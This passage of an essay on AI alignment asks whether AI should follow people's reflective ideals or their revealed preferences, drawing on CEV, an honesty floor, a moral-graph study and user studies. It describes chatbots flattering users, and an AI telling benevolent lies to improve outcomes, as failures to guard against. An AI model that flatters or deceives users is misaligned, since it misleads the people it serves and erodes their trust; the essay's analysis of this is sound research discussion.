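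Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would rely less on such guesses. They argue that AI should not copy the preferences people reveal, and propose a fixed minimum standard, or "floor". An AI should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it can adapt to what different people and cultures value, such as how they weigh family duties against a career. They describe the floor as what people, on reflection, hope for in an AI, including that it be "accurate rather than flattering".

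The studies of flattery support part of this. People say they want truthful AI, and many then rate something else higher. But the paper's argument covers more than urges. The values it says AI should not reproduce include the belief that parents must use physical punishment to bring up a child properly, which it attributes to roughly 30% of adults worldwide. Many of these people endorse the practice rather than giving in to a temper they regret, and some presumably aspire to be stricter. Calling their view a flaw requires a moral argument as well as an appeal to their aspirations.

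The floor would not settle the matter either. An accurate AI would tell these parents that the practice harms children's development and mental health, and some would change their minds. Others would carry on hitting their children, which is legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Requiring lawfulness would also have been a problem in Huck Finn's town. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as predictable and impartial rules, not obedience to every statute. This definition helps, but a court could still apply a law about runaway slaves predictably.

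They also explain how their proposal differs from CEV. If an idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, while an AI with their floor would refuse. An AI can only estimate what idealised people would want, and a rule against lying gives some protection if the estimate is wrong. Anyone who trusts the extrapolation, however, will see the rule as an arbitrary veto.

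### Asking which value is wiser

Researchers could ask people to compare ideals instead of fixing them in advance. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and summarised what each person thought the AI should pay attention to. Participants read stories about someone who had moved from one of these values to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to the ones people considered wiser.

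This differs from a vote because a value that few people began with can rank first if others recognise it as an improvement. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly. About 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked first.

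In Yudkowsky's terms, the study looks for wishes at short distance, which people accept as soon as they hear the explanation. It is perhaps the closest anyone has come to asking ordinary people for the judgements that CEV needs. Its weak point is that a language model wrote the stories, and a well-told story can make almost any change sound like growth. The researchers could check for this by also telling each story in reverse, with the person moving from the supposedly wiser value to the other one and feeling just as pleased. If participants approved of the change in both directions, they would be responding to the storytelling.

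### Ideals for show

Economists might object that all this takes people's words too seriously. They have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, partly because people tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. A man who says he wants more documentaries but watches football every night may love football and be embarrassed about it. If Byrnes is right that people's ideals are strongly influenced by their wish for approval, that wish is especially likely to affect how they answer a survey.

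This is a good reason to doubt any single answer, but it doesn't make the man's viewing habits a better guide. Ruth may spend long evenings watching videos because she loves them or because she can't stop. One could tell the difference by letting her set a limit in private. If she sets it every morning and overrides it every night, she is probably in real conflict. If she stops setting it as soon as the researchers stop asking, she may have stated the ideal to impress them.

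Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar by giving participants a stake in whether they would use the same chatbot again, and the participants did not ask for more flattery. Participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues mostly chose the flattering chatbot, but they did so after only three exchanges with each chatbot and with a personal problem on their minds. Someone who wants sympathy just after a quarrel might reasonably want criticism the next day.

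### Overriding urges for someone's own good

The opposite worry is that an AI that relies on people's ideals will start to manage people. A video service might cut Ruth off after ten videos because it predicts that she would approve on reflection. Even if the prediction is right, she could resent being cut off.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish, but they accept that this could become paternalism if a system has hidden values and nudges everyone towards them. In their view, a system guides a user with her consent when she asks it to help her keep to her own longer-term goals, but a developer who chooses her goals or enforces them on her behalf is imposing them, however good they are. They also think people who want a system that just follows instructions should be able to have one.

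Consent doesn't settle everything, because Ruth may agree to a limit in the morning and want it lifted at midnight. If the service enforces the limit, it favours her earlier choice over her later one, but if it always gives way, the limit is useless. She could choose in advance how hard the limit should be to change, for example by having any change take effect the next day. That delay would suit a limit on videos, but the service should let her immediately change a limit on anything she might urgently need, such as a way to contact friends.

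Kazeev and Phan point out a less visible form of paternalism. An AI trained to produce good outcomes will find that lies sometimes produce them. Overstating a treatment's benefits may lead a patient to take it more regularly, and a discouraging exaggeration may stop someone from starting a hopeless business. They regard such lies as the counterpart of flattery, which deceives users to please them rather than to improve them. They therefore make honesty a limit on the AI's actions that no benefit can outweigh. The AI may still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does.

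Some people also stand by their wish for reassurance. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how users react to ChatGPT, found that some credited its validation with improving their mental health and their lives. Others lost motivation and doubted their work once they realised the praise had been flattery. Under the full-information test, we would expect this second reaction from people who had wanted to do good work and had taken the praise as a sign that they were doing it. Someone who was lonely and wanted a kind word may lose much less on learning that a chatbot is kind to everyone. Removing all warmth from chatbots to protect the disappointed users would ignore the considered wishes of the lonely ones.

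### How far this is from extrapolation

None of these people became much wiser during the studies. Participants in the Twitter study answered a question about each tweet and moved on to the next. The longest flattery experiment lasted three weeks, and it did not tell participants how the flattery had affected them and then ask whether they still wanted it. Yudkowsky's dynamic, by contrast, might give Fred a year to think or fifty years to grow up.

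The studies also don't change people's drives. A user can choose a blunt chatbot and still long for praise, but she can't try out wanting it less. People who say they don't want to see angry tweets may want to be less angry, or may only want a quieter evening. CEV would have to distinguish these wishes, which the survey about tweets was not designed to do.

Researchers could get somewhat closer with existing tools. They could give people a flattering chatbot for one month and a candid one for another, show them how each had affected their quarrels and friendships, and then ask which they want for the next year. They could ask separately whether people would like to care less about praise. People might well give different answers for different purposes, wanting candour about a business plan and kindness after a funeral. An AI could act on these answers without deciding which reflects the person's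 true self.
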